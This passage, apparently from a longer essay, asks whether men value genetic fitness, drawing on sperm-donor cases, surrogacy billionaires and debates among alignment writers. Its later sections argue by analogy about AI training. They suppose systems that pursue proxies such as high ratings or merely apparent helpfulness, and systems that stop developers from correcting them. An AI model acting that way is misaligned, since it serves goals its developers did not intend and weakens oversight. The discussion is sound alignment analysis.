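Xu Bo, the founder of the Chinese games company Duoyi Network, used surrogates. *The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate* (Long, Foldy and Wei, 2025), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a confidential hearing in Los Angeles in 2023. Court staff had noticed that Xu was seeking parental rights to at least four unborn children and had fathered, or was in the process of fathering, at least eight more. According to people who were there, he told the judge by video that he hoped for about 20 children born in the United States. He wanted boys, whom he considered superior to girls, to take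 over his business one day. Nannies in California were raising several of the children, whom Xu had not yet met because he had been busy at work. The judge refused his request.

The number of Xu's children is uncertain. *Chinese gaming billionaire reportedly fathers 100-plus surrogate children* (Ngo, 2025) reports that a social media account linked to his company claimed more than 100, while a former partner has alleged as many as 300. According to the American campaign group Texas Right to Life, the company told the Journal that much of the newspaper's account was untrue, without specifying what, and later accused the Journal of fabrication. Only the 12 or so children in the court's records are supported by evidence from outside Xu's circle.

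Xu's stated reasons concern his company and his family's standing. He has written that he wants at least "50 high-quality sons", and he hopes that his children will marry Elon Musk's. Someone who cared only about spreading his genes would have less reason to insist on sons, because a daughter carries as many of his genes as a son does. He might still prefer sons if he expected each of them to father a hundred children, but Xu is not reported to have said so. Such a man also would not stop at 20 or 50 children. Surrogacy costs up to $200,000 a child, so the $1.1 billion that Fortune (2025) estimates Xu is worth could pay for thousands.

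Yet descent evidently matters to him to some extent. If he needed only capable heirs, he could adopt promising boys or appoint good managers, which would take less time and money than creating dozens of infants and waiting twenty years. Like the couples who pay for ICSI, he wants the children who will count as his to be genetically his, but he wants many more of them.

Other clients' motives look similar. Long and colleagues report that Wang Huiwu, an education executive, had ten girls through surrogates, with egg donors who included American models, and that people close to his company said he hoped to marry the girls to powerful men. Nathan Zhang, who runs a network of fertility clinics, said that some very rich clients wanted dozens or even hundreds of children to found a dynasty, and that Musk had become a role model for them. Zhang turned away a businessman who wanted more than 200 children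 at once and had no answer when Zhang asked how he planned to raise them.

The client who had no answer may have wanted descendants, since a man who wanted heirs or the company of his children would probably have given some thought to their upbringing. But a careful man who wanted descendants would have done so too, because neglected children may grow up to have fewer children of their own. The client may also have been copying Musk, or have been used to buying things in large quantities.

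### How rare these men are

The Netherlands is the best country to base an estimate on, because of its register and the publicity about Meijer. In 2021 de Volkskrant reported that three other mass donors were active there. The country has roughly three million men aged 18 to 45. The estimates below start with Meijer and these three men, and each is more favorable to critics of the sperm-bank argument than the last.

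| Assumption | Men | Per million men aged 18 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Meijer and the three others | 4 | 1 |
| Ten such men for every one detected | 40 | 13 |
| All 85 men on the register sought large numbers | 85 | 28 |
| The same, with ten for every one detected | 850 | 280 |
| The same, with 24 more who wanted to but failed screening | 21,250 | 7,100 |

The last row's figure of 24 failures comes from Cryos's acceptance rate of about 4 per cent. The resulting estimate is far too high, because it treats the Leiderdorp donors as men who sought very large numbers of children, and because a man whom the clinics reject can still offer his sperm online, as Meijer did. Even so, it is only 0.7 per cent of men. The second row's estimate of about one man in 75,000 is probably closer to the truth.

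Few men have come forward to donate as Meijer did, though the Dutch market had room for more of them. Dutch clinics carried out 1,712 treatments with donor sperm in 2024, according to the ministry's letter to parliament, and about 65 per cent of them used foreign donors. Patients sometimes waited more than two years for a Dutch donor. Even if every treatment had led to a birth, 50 men as prolific as Meijer could have fathered all the children. Until the new register came into use in 2025, clinics had no dependable way to stop a man from donating at several of them.

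The estimate omits men who would like hundreds of children but will not lie to get them, or whose wives object. There may be many more of these men than the estimate includes. But they put honesty or marriage ahead of having more descendants, as we would expect if the middle conclusion is right.

Billionaires are a useful comparison because surrogacy costs them almost nothing relative to their wealth and requires no deceit. There are about 3,000 in the world. Long and colleagues' report and the other cases here include about half a dozen rich men, not all of them billionaires, who have sought 10 or more children through surrogacy or sperm donation. If ten more existed for each one known, the total would equal about 2 per cent of the number of billionaires. The wish for so many children may therefore be somewhat more common, or at least more often acted on, among men who can easily afford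 it. Fear of scandal and the objections of wives must deter some of the others, but nearly all billionaires spend their money on something else.

These cases affect the three conclusions differently. One man who wants genetic descendants for their own sake is enough to refute the claim that no man does, and Meijer may well be such a man. He would also be a counterexample to Symons's claim that no part of the human mind is built to care about fitness, if his desire is more than an ordinary desire for status directed at an unusual goal. But Yudkowsky and Soares allow for a handful of exceptions, and if the exceptions are one man in 75,000, or even one in 140, the middle conclusion still holds for nearly everyone else.

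## What would count as valuing genetic fitness

Jonathan Meijer calls evolution a fable, yet he seems to want as many blood relatives as he can get. Whether he values genetic fitness depends on what "value" means. The same question arises about men who don't donate to sperm banks, because the argument treats this as evidence that they don't value fitness.

### Four ways of having a goal

A student has an explicit goal when she imagines becoming a doctor, wants it and plans how to get there. For most of history nobody could have had inclusive fitness as an explicit goal, because Hamilton defined it only in 1964. Yudkowsky made this point in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on why selection did not give people a conscious obsession with fitness.

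Reproduction may still be an implicit goal of sexual desire, which means only that the desire tended to produce children in the past. Yudkowsky writes in the same essay that our brains make sex pleasurable without checking whether it could lead to a child. A man's desires have this history even if he has had a vasectomy and is happy with it. The scarcity of donors at sperm banks is therefore no evidence against an implicit goal.

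An observer might describe a father of two as maximising his fitness but finding childcare expensive, and a childless man as doing the same but finding it more expensive still. Alex Flint, commenting on Soares's post, complained that we have so many degrees of freedom in explaining behaviour by values that we can make almost any value fit. Such an explanation is useful only if it predicts behaviour that the observer didn't use to construct it. Sperm donation is a good test because the donor pays nothing for childcare. Most men still don't donate, so the observer has to keep adding dislikes, perhaps of clinics and then of paperwork, to save the explanation.

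Flint added that a mistaken belief about one's own values can partly come true. Young people who wrongly think they ultimately want money may slowly come to do so. Similarly, a man who reads about natural selection and decides that his purpose is to spread his genes might acquire an explicit goal that selection never gave him.

Finally, a person might want what biologists call fitness while thinking of it as something else, just as people wanted water long before chemists knew what it was made of. James Payor, another commenter on Soares's post, suggested that our ancestors did have a sense of "multitude of my descendants" or of the power of their families, and said that some of these were among his own values. The idea is at least as old as Genesis, where God promises Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars, which readers were evidently expected to find attractive.

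Payor was disagreeing with Quintin Pope, who had argued that selection could not give us desires about a concept that none of our ancestors had. Pope replied that people are more likely to value older, related notions than fitness itself. If he is right, we should ask which of those notions men hold. A man who wanted many descendants would see the appeal of a sperm bank once he heard that a donor may have 25 children, even if he knew no biology. A man who wants "children of my own" usually means children who are genetically his and whom he will also bring up. A sperm bank offers him only the first, which may be why most men take no interest in it.

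### Functions and motives

Many people find the sperm-bank argument surprising because they assume that creatures shaped by selection must at some level want to reproduce. The philosopher David Buller criticised this inference in his essay *DeFreuding Evolutionary Psychology*. Ed Hagen's *Response to Buller* reprints the essay with Hagen's comments between the paragraphs. Hagen worked at the Center for Evolutionary Psychology in Santa Barbara, so he was defending his own field.

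Buller traces the mistake to the phrase "in order to", which people use for both motives and evolutionary functions. If someone goes to the freezer in order to get ice cream, the thought of getting it is among the causes of his going. If a male lion kills cubs in order to bring their mother back into heat, the phrase means that killing cubs had this effect for ancestral lions, who left more offspring as a result. The lion need not have thought about it. People can then join a motive and a function in one chain, saying that a man flirts in order to have sex and has sex in order to reproduce. Since he denies wanting to reproduce, they conclude that he must want to unconsciously.

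The psychologist David Buss had already called this confusion the "sociobiological fallacy", the mistake of treating a theory of where our mental mechanisms came from as a theory of what they are like. In 1995 he illustrated it with sperm banks, asking why men were not "all lined up to give donations" if their goal was to maximise fitness.

Buller thought that some of Buss's colleagues had committed a smaller version of the fallacy. They credited people with unconscious wishes for the components of inclusive fitness, such as a mate with good genes, though not with a wish for inclusive fitness as a whole. The sperm-competition researchers Robin Baker and Mark Bellis, for example, suggested that a man who "accidentally" slips out of a condom is following an unconscious programme for reproducing. Buller asks why men don't slip out of condoms more often, and why more women don't forget their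 pills. People are clever at getting what they want, so a hidden wish for offspring should succeed more often. He thinks it simpler to suppose there is no such wish, and that people want sex and love, and care about their children's welfare.

Hagen agrees that these inferences are mistakes and that prominent evolutionists, apparently including Hamilton, have made them. He denies that most evolutionary psychologists do. In his view, those who write about "unconscious" motives are trying, awkwardly, to set aside the question of intent. For example, a woman who is ovulating may be drawn to the best-looking man in the room without intending to collect good genes, though the attraction may exist because it once brought good genes to her ancestors' children.

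Hagen also thinks that Buller trusts people's accounts of themselves too much. Hagen imagines three men who are angry with their partners. One says that women should not be out at night, another says that his partner had promised to cook him dinner, and the third says that he was jealous of his partner's friendship with another man. Hagen suspects that all three are jealous and that only the third fully knows it.

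This example leaves open whether a man might want descendants without knowing it. But we can recognise jealousy in the first two men because they behave like the third, whatever reasons they give. By the same standard, if men had an unconscious goal of reproducing like the one Alexander proposed, we would expect many of them to donate to sperm banks, and few do.

According to Hagen, Buller also failed to explain why the fallacy is a fallacy. Hagen's own explanation is that people cannot compute their present fitness, because it depends on what happens to their genes in the future, and they cannot maximise what they cannot compute. This seems too strong. Investors cannot compute next year's share prices, yet they want high returns and act on estimates. Any man can estimate that fathering ten donor-conceived children will probably leave him with more descendants than fathering none.

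Buller and Hagen also disagree about whether the mind has a general ability to reason, which affects how much men's failure to donate proves. Buller argues that if specialised mechanisms kept failing, selection would have favoured minds in which general reasoning could take over. Hagen replies that every adaptation is specialised, including those for abstract matters. Buller's later critique, *Evolutionary Psychology*, gives the example of a girl who learns to choose peaches by copying her parents and later learns to choose men by copying other women, so that one mechanism, learning from others, solves both problems.

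If Buller is right, a man who wished for descendants could use all of his intelligence to get them, and it would be strange for him to overlook sperm banks. On Hagen's view, a specialised wish might lead him to use only the old ways of having descendants. That would weaken the sperm-bank argument, although people who wanted to talk to distant relatives easily saw that a telephone would help.

Buller's distinction removes a bad reason for believing that men want to spread their genes. It does not show that they don't want to, because a person can also want what a trait evolved to achieve. Yudkowsky drew the same line between the two kinds of explanation in a 2009 post, *The Evolutionary-Cognitive Boundary*, which discussed a study of parents' grief for a child. The study found that this grief closely follows the number of children that a child of that age could have expected to have in a hunter-gatherer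 society, rather than the different pattern in modern societies. Yudkowsky was not troubled by this, because selection matched grief to reproductive prospects long ago, and the parents simply grieve. But he would have been very disturbed to learn that parents did not grieve for a child they knew to be sterile.

A parent who valued children only for the sake of genetic fitness would care less about a son on learning that he was infertile, except as someone who might help his siblings raise families. Parents who are sad at such news are usually sad for the son, so they value him for something other than fitness, though they may still value having grandchildren to some extent.

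### The bone-marrow parallel

Very few people ever give bone marrow, and many who could join a donor register have never done so. We don't conclude from this that they place no value on saving lives. That conclusion would rest on the same reasoning as the sperm-bank argument, since these people know about donation, could donate fairly easily, and don't.

One difference lies in the numbers. A volunteer usually joins a register with a form and a cheek swab, and he hears nothing more unless he matches a patient. Suppose that joining takes half an hour, that he has a 1 in 200 chance of being asked, that donating would then cost him 40 hours, and that there is an even chance that it would save someone whom no other donor could have saved. These figures are invented, but they show how the formula used earlier for sperm donors applies. If he doesn't join, he values a stranger's life at no more than

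(0.5 + 0.005 × 40) / (0.005 × 0.5) = 280 hours.

That is seven working weeks, compared with a limit of about nine hours per child for a man who ignores a sperm bank. The marrow evidence is therefore compatible with a much stronger concern.

Someone who cares about saving lives may reasonably ignore the marrow register and help in another way, such as giving blood or sending money to a hospital. A man who wants descendants can have children at home, but that gives him little reason not to donate sperm, since he can do both.

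The most important difference is in people's other behavior. Most people would give marrow to a brother who needed it. They admire strangers who donate, and someone who has been meaning to join the register for years may feel slightly guilty about not having done so. This shows that they value saving lives, even though they have not joined the register. There is little similar evidence that people value genetic fitness. Men do not generally admire a sperm donor for having fifty offspring, or blame themselves at 45 for never having donated. When Emond and Scheib asked men directly, far fewer were willing to donate sperm for insemination than for research.

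The parallel may show that people value strangers' lives much less than they say. But it would be wrong to conclude that they don't value them at all, since a woman who has never heard of the register may still jump into a river to save a child. So the parallel is a good objection to inferring the strong conclusion, that men don't value fitness at all, from the lack of donors alone, but a much weaker objection to the middle conclusion, that they give fitness little weight.

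### Valuing without maximising

A person can value something a great deal without wanting as much of it as possible. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon used friendship to attack the view that the only proper response to something valuable is to bring about more of it. Someone who betrayed a friend so that several strangers could become friends with one another would not be showing how much he valued friendship. In *Value and Friendship*, Thomas Hurka replies that people who hold the view Scanlon attacks can agree that the betrayal is wrong. They can say that what happens to a person's own friends has more value, from his point of view, than similar events in strangers' lives.

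On either account, a woman can be devoted to her three friends without wanting thirty. Someone who thinks humans do care about fitness can therefore ask why a man can't be devoted to his genetic line and content with two children.

A man may care far more about the two children he raises than about twenty he might have through a sperm bank. His concern then depends on his relationship with the children, so he values something other than genetic fitness, which counts every child equally.

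A man would come closer to valuing fitness if he valued every genetic child, but each one less than the last. Suppose that he values n children at √n. The first child then adds 1, the second adds 0.41 and the twentieth adds 0.11. A father of two would gain 0.32 from a third child, about a third of what a childless man would gain from his first. He might well decide that 0.32 was not worth a year of appointments even though he valued having more descendants, so his refusal would not be evidence of indifference.

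However, a sperm donor can have many children at once. If a father of two became a donor and had 25 more, his total would rise from √2 to √27, a gain of 3.8. A childless man would gain 5. With the 4 per cent chance of acceptance at Cryos, the expected gains are about 0.15 and 0.2, so the father has three-quarters as much reason to apply as the childless man. The expected burden worked out earlier was nine hours. A father who declines must therefore value his own first child at less than about 60 hours of his time, which is absurd.

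To explain why fathers don't donate sperm, we have to assume that their interest in further children falls much faster than a square root would imply. This is plausible, since many parents feel that two children are enough.

Childless men cannot give this explanation, because their next child would be their first. A student of 20 who expects to have a family can come close to it, since he may feel that his wish for descendants is already met. That does not explain why a man of 40 who doubts he will ever have children doesn't donate. By the same arithmetic he has at least as much to gain from donating as anyone, and Cryos would consider him until he was 45. A few men do donate for this reason, judging by the former donors who ticked the answer about passing on their genes in case they never had children. If only the low chance of acceptance held other childless men back, they would still have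 to value a first genetic child at less than 45 hours of their time. More probably they feel that a child growing up in another family would not give them what they want from having one.

### Replacing a child's DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their strong conclusion mainly on a thought experiment in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, a treatment replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery, making the person immune to every illness and healthy for much longer. To set aside ordinary worries about new technology, they stipulate that the treatment has no harmful side effects and does not alter the personality. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it. Some might hold out at first, but the treatment would eventually become ubiquitous once it was cheap and proven. They conclude that we like having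 children and families but do not care about propagating our DNA.

The case tries to separate two things that have always gone together, which is the right way to find out which of them people want. It also has an advantage over sperm donation, because a parent's unease about strangers raising his child doesn't affect the answer. Soares had asked a shorter version of the question in 2022: if your children were going to move to silicon, would you protest that this destroyed almost all the value at stake?

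One weakness is that the evidence is a prediction about how parents would react. Yudkowsky and Soares support it by pointing out that people have always accepted technologies that gave them more of what they liked, such as tasty food and sex without reproduction. But couples who use contraception can still have children later, so they need not give up anything permanently. A survey could at least find out what parents say now, although the surveys of sperm donors show that people's predictions about themselves can be very wrong.

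The treatment also brings an enormous benefit, so parents who accept it show only that they value their child's DNA less than a long life free of disease for that child. Most parents would sell their house for this, and nobody would infer that they placed no value on the house. A treatment that only replaced the DNA would be a much better test. We could then ask how much parents would pay to have the original restored. If they would not give up a day's wages, they would care very little about DNA as such. Yudkowsky and Soares might fairly reply that they predicted delight, whereas parents giving up something precious for their child's health would have mixed feelings. But this reply makes the argument depend still more on how people would feel.

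Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout under Soares's essay, raised a different objection. He argued that the history of selection does not settle whether fitness has to involve genomes or could involve the same information in another form. If the new machinery carried a child's inherited traits and passed them on to the next generation, one could say that the parents' line was continuing in another material. Parents who accepted such a treatment would have shown that they did not value DNA itself, but they might still value descent.

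Soares partly concedes this. He agrees that it makes no sense to ask whether evolution "wanted" us to have many descendants or many copies of our genome, since evolution does not want anything. But the difference matters for learning what people value. In the supplement's version, Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify whether the treated children's children would inherit anything through the new machinery. Suppose they would not, and every later generation would resemble its grandparents no more than it would resemble a randomly chosen family. Some parents who welcomed the original treatment would probably hesitate over this one.

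The preference for ICSI over a donor's sperm suggests the same thing. But couples who use ICSI are choosing whose child they will have, whereas the parents in the thought experiment already have a child and are deciding how to treat her. If her DNA were replaced at age six, she would still have come from them, so parents who care about where their children came from could accept the treatment without inconsistency.

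The strong conclusion is still true in one sense, because parents who care about a child's origin are not valuing the future number of copies of their genes, which is what fitness measures. The thought experiment makes it plausible that few parents value that number for its own sake, but it does not show that parents care only about company and love and would be as happy with any other healthy child.

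### The case that some people do maximise fitness

Shoshannah Tekofsky's reply to Soares, now titled *Deprecated*, is the best-known attempt to find counterexamples among ordinary people. She says that some people, mostly women among those she knows, make every major decision with the quality and quantity of their offspring in mind. They choose partners for their health and promise as parents, and turn down careers that would not fit with a family. She thought they were a minority but expected them to become the majority over generations, because with contraception, people who merely like sex no longer have many children.

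Soares asked whether readers would let someone remove their enjoyment of beautiful scenery and install a mechanism that served fitness better. Tekofsky thought that people would refuse only because brain surgery is frightening. She proposed pills instead, including one that would make people crave exactly the foods that kept them in the best health, and argued that most people would take at least one of them. A commenter answered that he would take the food pill because he was trying to lose weight and wanted to live longer. His choice would raise his fitness, but it had not occurred to him that the pill might let him have more children.

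Soares also asked whether readers would agree to be killed immediately and replaced by something made of the same atoms that would work as hard as possible to spread their genes. Tekofsky would refuse too, and she wrote that this was when she noticed her confusion over definitions. If the replacement could produce a thousand extra descendants, anyone who refuses values each of those descendants at less than a thousandth of their own life.

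She later marked the essay as deprecated and withdrew its title and main claim. She explained that she had been using "optimiser" in its everyday sense, in which a student who studies every waking hour except for one evening a week with her partner is optimising her grades. In the strict sense, an optimiser for fitness gives up anything else whenever doing so would increase fitness. The retraction leaves part of the question open, because the everyday sense is close to what most people mean by valuing something highly, and she never withdrew her description of the people she knows.

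She also did not withdraw her description of herself. She wrote that during her first pregnancy she came to feel part of an organism that extends over generations, and that her own survival began to seem secondary to that of her bloodline. She would mind a break in the continuity, but not her descendants moving to silicon. This is a wish about descent that she consciously holds and understands through an idea of her own.

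One commenter doubted that Tekofsky's feeling was a wish for fitness. A woman who valued inclusive fitness would have felt the same way about her cousins before she was pregnant, only less strongly. By Hamilton's weights, four cousins should matter to her as much as one child. A feeling that begins with pregnancy looks more like a mother's love, which selection favoured because it increased fitness, though a mother need not love her child for that reason. Tekofsky had also written, under Soares's post, that her poor eyesight was not part of the bloodline she identified with, but Hamilton's formula counts a gene for poor eyesight as much as any other.

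Other commenters suggested ways to recognise a person who values fitness. Rob Bensinger pointed out that wealthier countries tend to have lower birth rates, so parents who wanted as many descendants as possible should be tempted to raise their children poor, with few options. Most parents would find the idea revolting. Another commenter, under *Deprecated*, observed that the fertility doctors he had read about took an opportunity that was in front of them, but that none had spent money on surrogates or bribed their colleagues to use their sperm, though they could have afforded it.

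A third test, from the same discussion, allows for poor planning. Suppose a man says he sleeps with a different woman every night because he wants as many children as possible, and someone tells him that he would have far more by donating to a clinic. If he gives up sex at once to save his sperm for donation, he planned poorly but told the truth about his motive. The commenter doubted that any of the men who supposedly try to have as many children as they can would do this. If they would not, they want some combination of children and pleasure, and a researcher would have to measure how much of one they would give up for the other.

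## What the argument shows about training AI systems

Developers trying to find out what an AI system wants have the same difficulty as a researcher trying to find out whether a man wants children or only sex. A system may score well throughout its training because it wants what its developers want, or because it wants something else that happened to earn the same scores. The difference will show only in situations where the two goals lead to different actions. Sperm banks put men in such a situation, which is why writers on AI risk find them interesting.

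### From taste buds to sperm banks

Yudkowsky first made the point about food, in his post *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which mentions neither AI nor sperm banks. The title comes from a remark by Tooby and Cosmides that organisms are best thought of as carrying out their adaptations, not as maximising fitness. His example, like one of Symons's, was the taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to scarce foods and now leads them to ice cream. He wrote that nobody with the deliberate goal of maximising fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This is a little strong, since one cookie does no harm and might help someone attract a mate, but people eat far more cookies than that would explain.

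Eliezer Yudkowsky compared taste buds to a screwdriver. The screwdriver's purpose exists only in its designer's mind, and the screwdriver will not reshape itself to fit a different kind of screw. A taste bud is a sensor connected to brain circuits that make a person want more of what they have just eaten. It exists because generations of ancestors who liked sugar ate and reproduced, but nothing in it refers to descendants. Similarly, a trained network contains whatever adjustments raised its score, and its developer's intention is not part of it.

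A commenter objected that one might as well call Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, an instruction-executer. It does execute instructions, and that is how it tries to win. Another commenter answered that Deep Blue rates each position by how good it is for winning and chooses its moves accordingly, whereas animals do not rate their actions by fitness. A trained AI system could work either way, and a rising training score is compatible with both. It might contain some representation of its developers' objective and use it to choose its actions, or it might have a collection of habits and tastes that did well in training.

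In 2022 Soares applied the idea to AI in a post about what he called the "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its good behaviour does not. He wrote that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and that they could not have reasoned about fitness. Their descendants can reason about fitness, but they did not start eating for the sake of it, and they invented condoms.

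Sperm banks came up in the comments on Soares's second post of that year, where the commenter TekhneMakre pointed out that the banks pay donors rather than charging them. Martin Randall replied that banks accept few applicants, which clinic records partly support. TekhneMakre granted this but said the case still felt like a slam dunk. By 2025 the example was in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

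Selection for fitness produced people who can understand fitness but mostly don't pursue it. By analogy, training on an objective can produce an intelligent system that does not want that objective, so developers cannot assume that a system wants whatever they rewarded.

### "Not necessarily" and "cannot possibly"

How much this establishes became clearer in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a 2023 essay in which Jacob Cannell attacked Soares's use of human evolution. One commenter distinguished several claims about a learning algorithm that rewards some outcome X:

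- The trained model will not necessarily want X explicitly.
- The trained model cannot possibly want X explicitly.
- If developers take no special care, the model will fail catastrophically to achieve X, with some probability that one has to fill in.

The commenter thought that human evolution is an example of the "not necessarily" claim. Most people have never heard of inclusive fitness, and many who know that donating sperm or eggs would raise theirs still don't donate. But human evolution is also a counterexample to the "cannot possibly" claim, because among billions of people there is almost certainly someone who knows what inclusive fitness is and wants to maximise their own. One such person is enough, though Jonathan Meijer is not quite an example because of his opinion of evolution.

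Rare exceptions may matter more for AI than for people, because a developer who found one network with the right goals could copy it as often as they liked, whereas nobody can copy one man's desires into other men. But the developer would first have to recognise that network, which could be difficult because a network with the wrong goals might score equally well.

Sperm banks are nearly useless for estimating the probability. The commenter guessed that Soares would put it at perhaps 90 per cent or more. He refused to give a general figure himself, because he thought the answer depends on the algorithm. He guessed about 50 per cent for the kind of algorithm he expected developers to use for human-level AI, which he thought would differ from both evolution and today's language models. He did not base this guess on evolution, which he considered too unlike AI training to help.

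Even someone who ignored those differences would learn little. Suppose he starts with no idea how often such a process fails to produce an agent that wants X, and so treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. He then counts humans as one failure. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of failure next time is

(1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3,

up from 1/2. He has no second case to add, because no other species can understand fitness. And if he asks how often such a process fails *catastrophically to achieve* X, humans count as a success so far, since there are eight billion of them, and the same rule gives 1/3.

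### Did evolution fail?

Cannell measured evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes, and estimated that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than one would expect of a great ape species. He compared Soares to an engineer who criticises one part of a machine and ignores how well the machine works. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, Cannell argued, we would expect to find the ruins of cities built by clever dinosaurs or elephants. He also argued that it does not matter that most individuals fall short, since selection works only if some individuals reproduce more than others. On this view, the lack of volunteers at sperm banks does not matter, because the species is flourishing without them.

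He also objected to counting anything below the maximum as a failure. The greatest fortune anyone could have might be $100 trillion, but nobody says that a man with $100 billion has failed at being rich. That is a fair reply to anyone who infers failure only from the fact that men could have more children than they do. It does not answer the middle conclusion, which is about how little men will give up for an extra child, whereas a man with $100 billion usually did a great deal to get his fortune.

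The missing ruins are weak evidence that intelligence is safe for a species. A commenter who replied to Cannell listed three possible explanations for their absence. Intelligent species may rarely lose interest in reproducing. They may often lose interest, but intelligence may be so rare that we should not expect to find any ruins. Or the first intelligent species may usually leave biology behind, so that no later one evolves. The commenter thought the truth was a combination of the last two, in which case the absence of ruins is no sign that intelligence is safe. Cannell had noted in the essay that if our ancestors had died out in this way, we would not be here to discuss it.

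His critics had a more basic complaint, that selection favours genes for becoming more common relative to other genes in the same population, not for being numerous. TekhneMakre illustrated the difference with a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy makes every member reproduce slightly less.

Suppose carriers always have 10 per cent more children than non-carriers. Leaving that advantage aside, suppose that the gene's harm to the whole species lowers everybody's number of children by 30 per cent by the time everybody has it. The gene keeps spreading, because at every stage its carriers do better than their neighbours. When it has spread to everyone, the average person has

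1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77

times as many children as before. If the population was just replacing itself, it now shrinks by nearly a quarter in each generation. A gene with the opposite effects, which would have made the whole species more numerous, dies out. TekhneMakre added that this depends on the species having already filled its environment. While it still has room to grow, selection comes closer to favouring sheer numbers.

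Cannell answered that a gene which drives its species extinct disappears too, so selection must also act on larger units, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread at their expense. TekhneMakre accepted that selection occurs between species but thought nearly all the selection that builds complicated things, such as brains, occurs within species. That is the standard view among biologists, and if it is right, population size is a poor measure of what selection favoured.

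Humans as a whole cannot succeed or fail by the better measure, because the shares of all the versions of a gene add up to one even if the population grows 10,000 times larger. Only particular people's genes can gain or lose share. A man who fathers 25 donor-conceived children raises the share of his genes, while his neighbours who ignore the sperm bank let theirs fall slightly. Cannell's critics are therefore right that evolution produced misaligned minds, in the sense that people do not try to increase what evolution selected for, and Cannell is right that evolution succeeded, in the sense that the species is thriving.

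Which of them matters for AI depends on what one fears. Cannell thought the fear was extinction, and pointed out that human minds have not driven human genes extinct. Several critics replied that this could still happen. People with more wealth and education tend to have fewer children, and some of the people building advanced AI hope to move human minds onto computers, which could end the use of DNA. Another commenter wrote that evolution had lost control of the outcome, and that a developer who had lost control of an AI in the same way would be alarmed even if the AI had done no harm so far.

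Cannell called this circular because his opponents were predicting that humans will abandon their genes and then using that prediction as evidence that AI will abandon its makers. The charge is fair against anyone who treats a future extinction as if it had already happened. But what people want now is evidence about what they may do later. As one critic put it, a developer who looked inside an AI and found it planning to kill him would have hard evidence against it before it acted. Men's lack of interest in sperm banks is a much milder example, and it shows that we should not expect most men to put their genes first if their desires and their genes come into conflict.

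Cannell could also say that selection is still at work. People who want children will leave more descendants than people who don't, so any loss of interest in having children should correct itself. One of his critics replied that this would take too long, and that people will probably have ended DNA-based life, or at least reduced it to a small part of all life, well before sperm donors take over the gene pool. The earlier rough calculation that one gene variant would take some 11,000 years to become common supports this reply. Another commenter noted that natural selection automatically pushes organisms back towards fitness, while an engineered system is pushed towards human ethics only if someone arranges it. Developers can keep correcting an AI system only while they notice its errors and the system does not prevent it.

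The commenter who distinguished the claims about X thought the two sides were emphasising opposite ends of a scale. Cannell stressed that things could have been much worse for our genes, since people might have cared nothing for their children, while the commenter stressed that they could have been much better, since men might have paid their life savings to become sperm donors.

### Does training resemble natural selection?

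Quintin Pope, commenting on Soares's post, argued that the human case tells us almost nothing about AI, because selection shapes minds indirectly. It acts on genes, which build a brain with a way of learning and some built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of eating, and a person then acquires values by living. Pope compared this to steering a plane to a particular airport when one can only alter the shape of its body before take-off and doesn't know where the airport is. The usual method of training a neural network directly alters the system that acts. After each batch of examples, it calculates how to change every connection in the network to improve the score.

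James Payor replied that training changes whatever connections will improve the score, rather than acting on a separate part of the network that holds the values. Like natural selection, it does this regardless of how the improvement comes about. He thought the result would be a tangle that further training does not tidy up. As possible evidence, he mentioned that a language model trained only to continue text is hard to retrain to fill a gap in the middle, though a model trained on both tasks from the start learns to fill gaps easily.

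Pope is right that training has finer control than natural selection, but finer control over behaviour does not guarantee control over goals. If two networks have different goals but give the same correct answers to every training example, training will not correct either goal, however precise it is. Developers can reduce this danger by including examples on which the goals would lead to different answers, provided that they think of them. Natural selection could not do this with sperm banks, which did not exist when human motives evolved.

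Fitness is also unusually hard to reward. A decision's effects on fitness take decades to appear, and by then no one could trace them to that decision. Pope thought that even a very good learner would struggle to come to want fitness from such feedback. A language model, by contrast, gets corrections within seconds. This fast feedback helps less when developers want good long-term results, such as sound career advice, because they have to reward advice that looks good today.

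Much of the argument in the comments was over whether evolution counts as reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries things and receives rewards. Cannell said it does not, because evolution tests many candidates at once and multiplies the better ones. He also said it has no reward signal standing in for a more complicated goal, whereas pleasure and pain in the brain stand in for fitness. His opponent cited a standard textbook definition of reinforcement learning as using observed rewards to learn a good policy, which evolution meets if the reward is fitness and the policy is a genome. He added that the reward need not stand in for anything, because the game-playing program AlphaZero was rewarded for winning, which was exactly what its programmers wanted.

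The quarrel over the name matters little, since both agreed that what a person learns during his own life is closer to AI training than evolution is. The comparison looks roughly like this:

| | Natural selection | Learning during a life | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which then build brains | Connections in one brain | Connections in one network |
| What drives the change | Differences in reproduction | Pleasure, pain, surprise | Errors in predicting text, then ratings of answers |
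| Time between changes | About 20 years or more | Moments | About a second |
| Did the learner have a concept of the target? | No | Sometimes | Usually |

If learning during a lifetime is a better parallel to training than evolution is, the human evidence is less discouraging. People tend to want the kinds of things that have given them pleasure. A child who enjoys chocolate comes to want it, and a man who enjoys his friends' company comes to value his friends. Similarly, a system that developers reward for helping people might well come to want to help them, but it might also come to want thanks, high ratings, or conversations in which helping is easy.

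Pope added a second difference, shown in the bottom row of the table. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value, so they have a concept of human values before their developers start rewarding them for acting on it, whereas our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness when evolution was selecting for it. Even if our ancestors had some notion of having many descendants, as Payor argued, it was far less developed than a model's concept of human values.

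This is the best reason to doubt that the sperm-bank example applies to AI, but it doesn't remove the worry. A model also has concepts of what human raters approve and of what merely looks helpful. Rewards could teach it to pursue one of these instead of the intended goal, and in most training examples all three lead to the same answer. Learning a concept late in life also doesn't create a desire for it. A man who reads Hamilton at 30 understands fitness and still ignores sperm banks, although he might have acted differently if someone had rewarded him for pursuing fitness since childhood.

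### How close is close enough?

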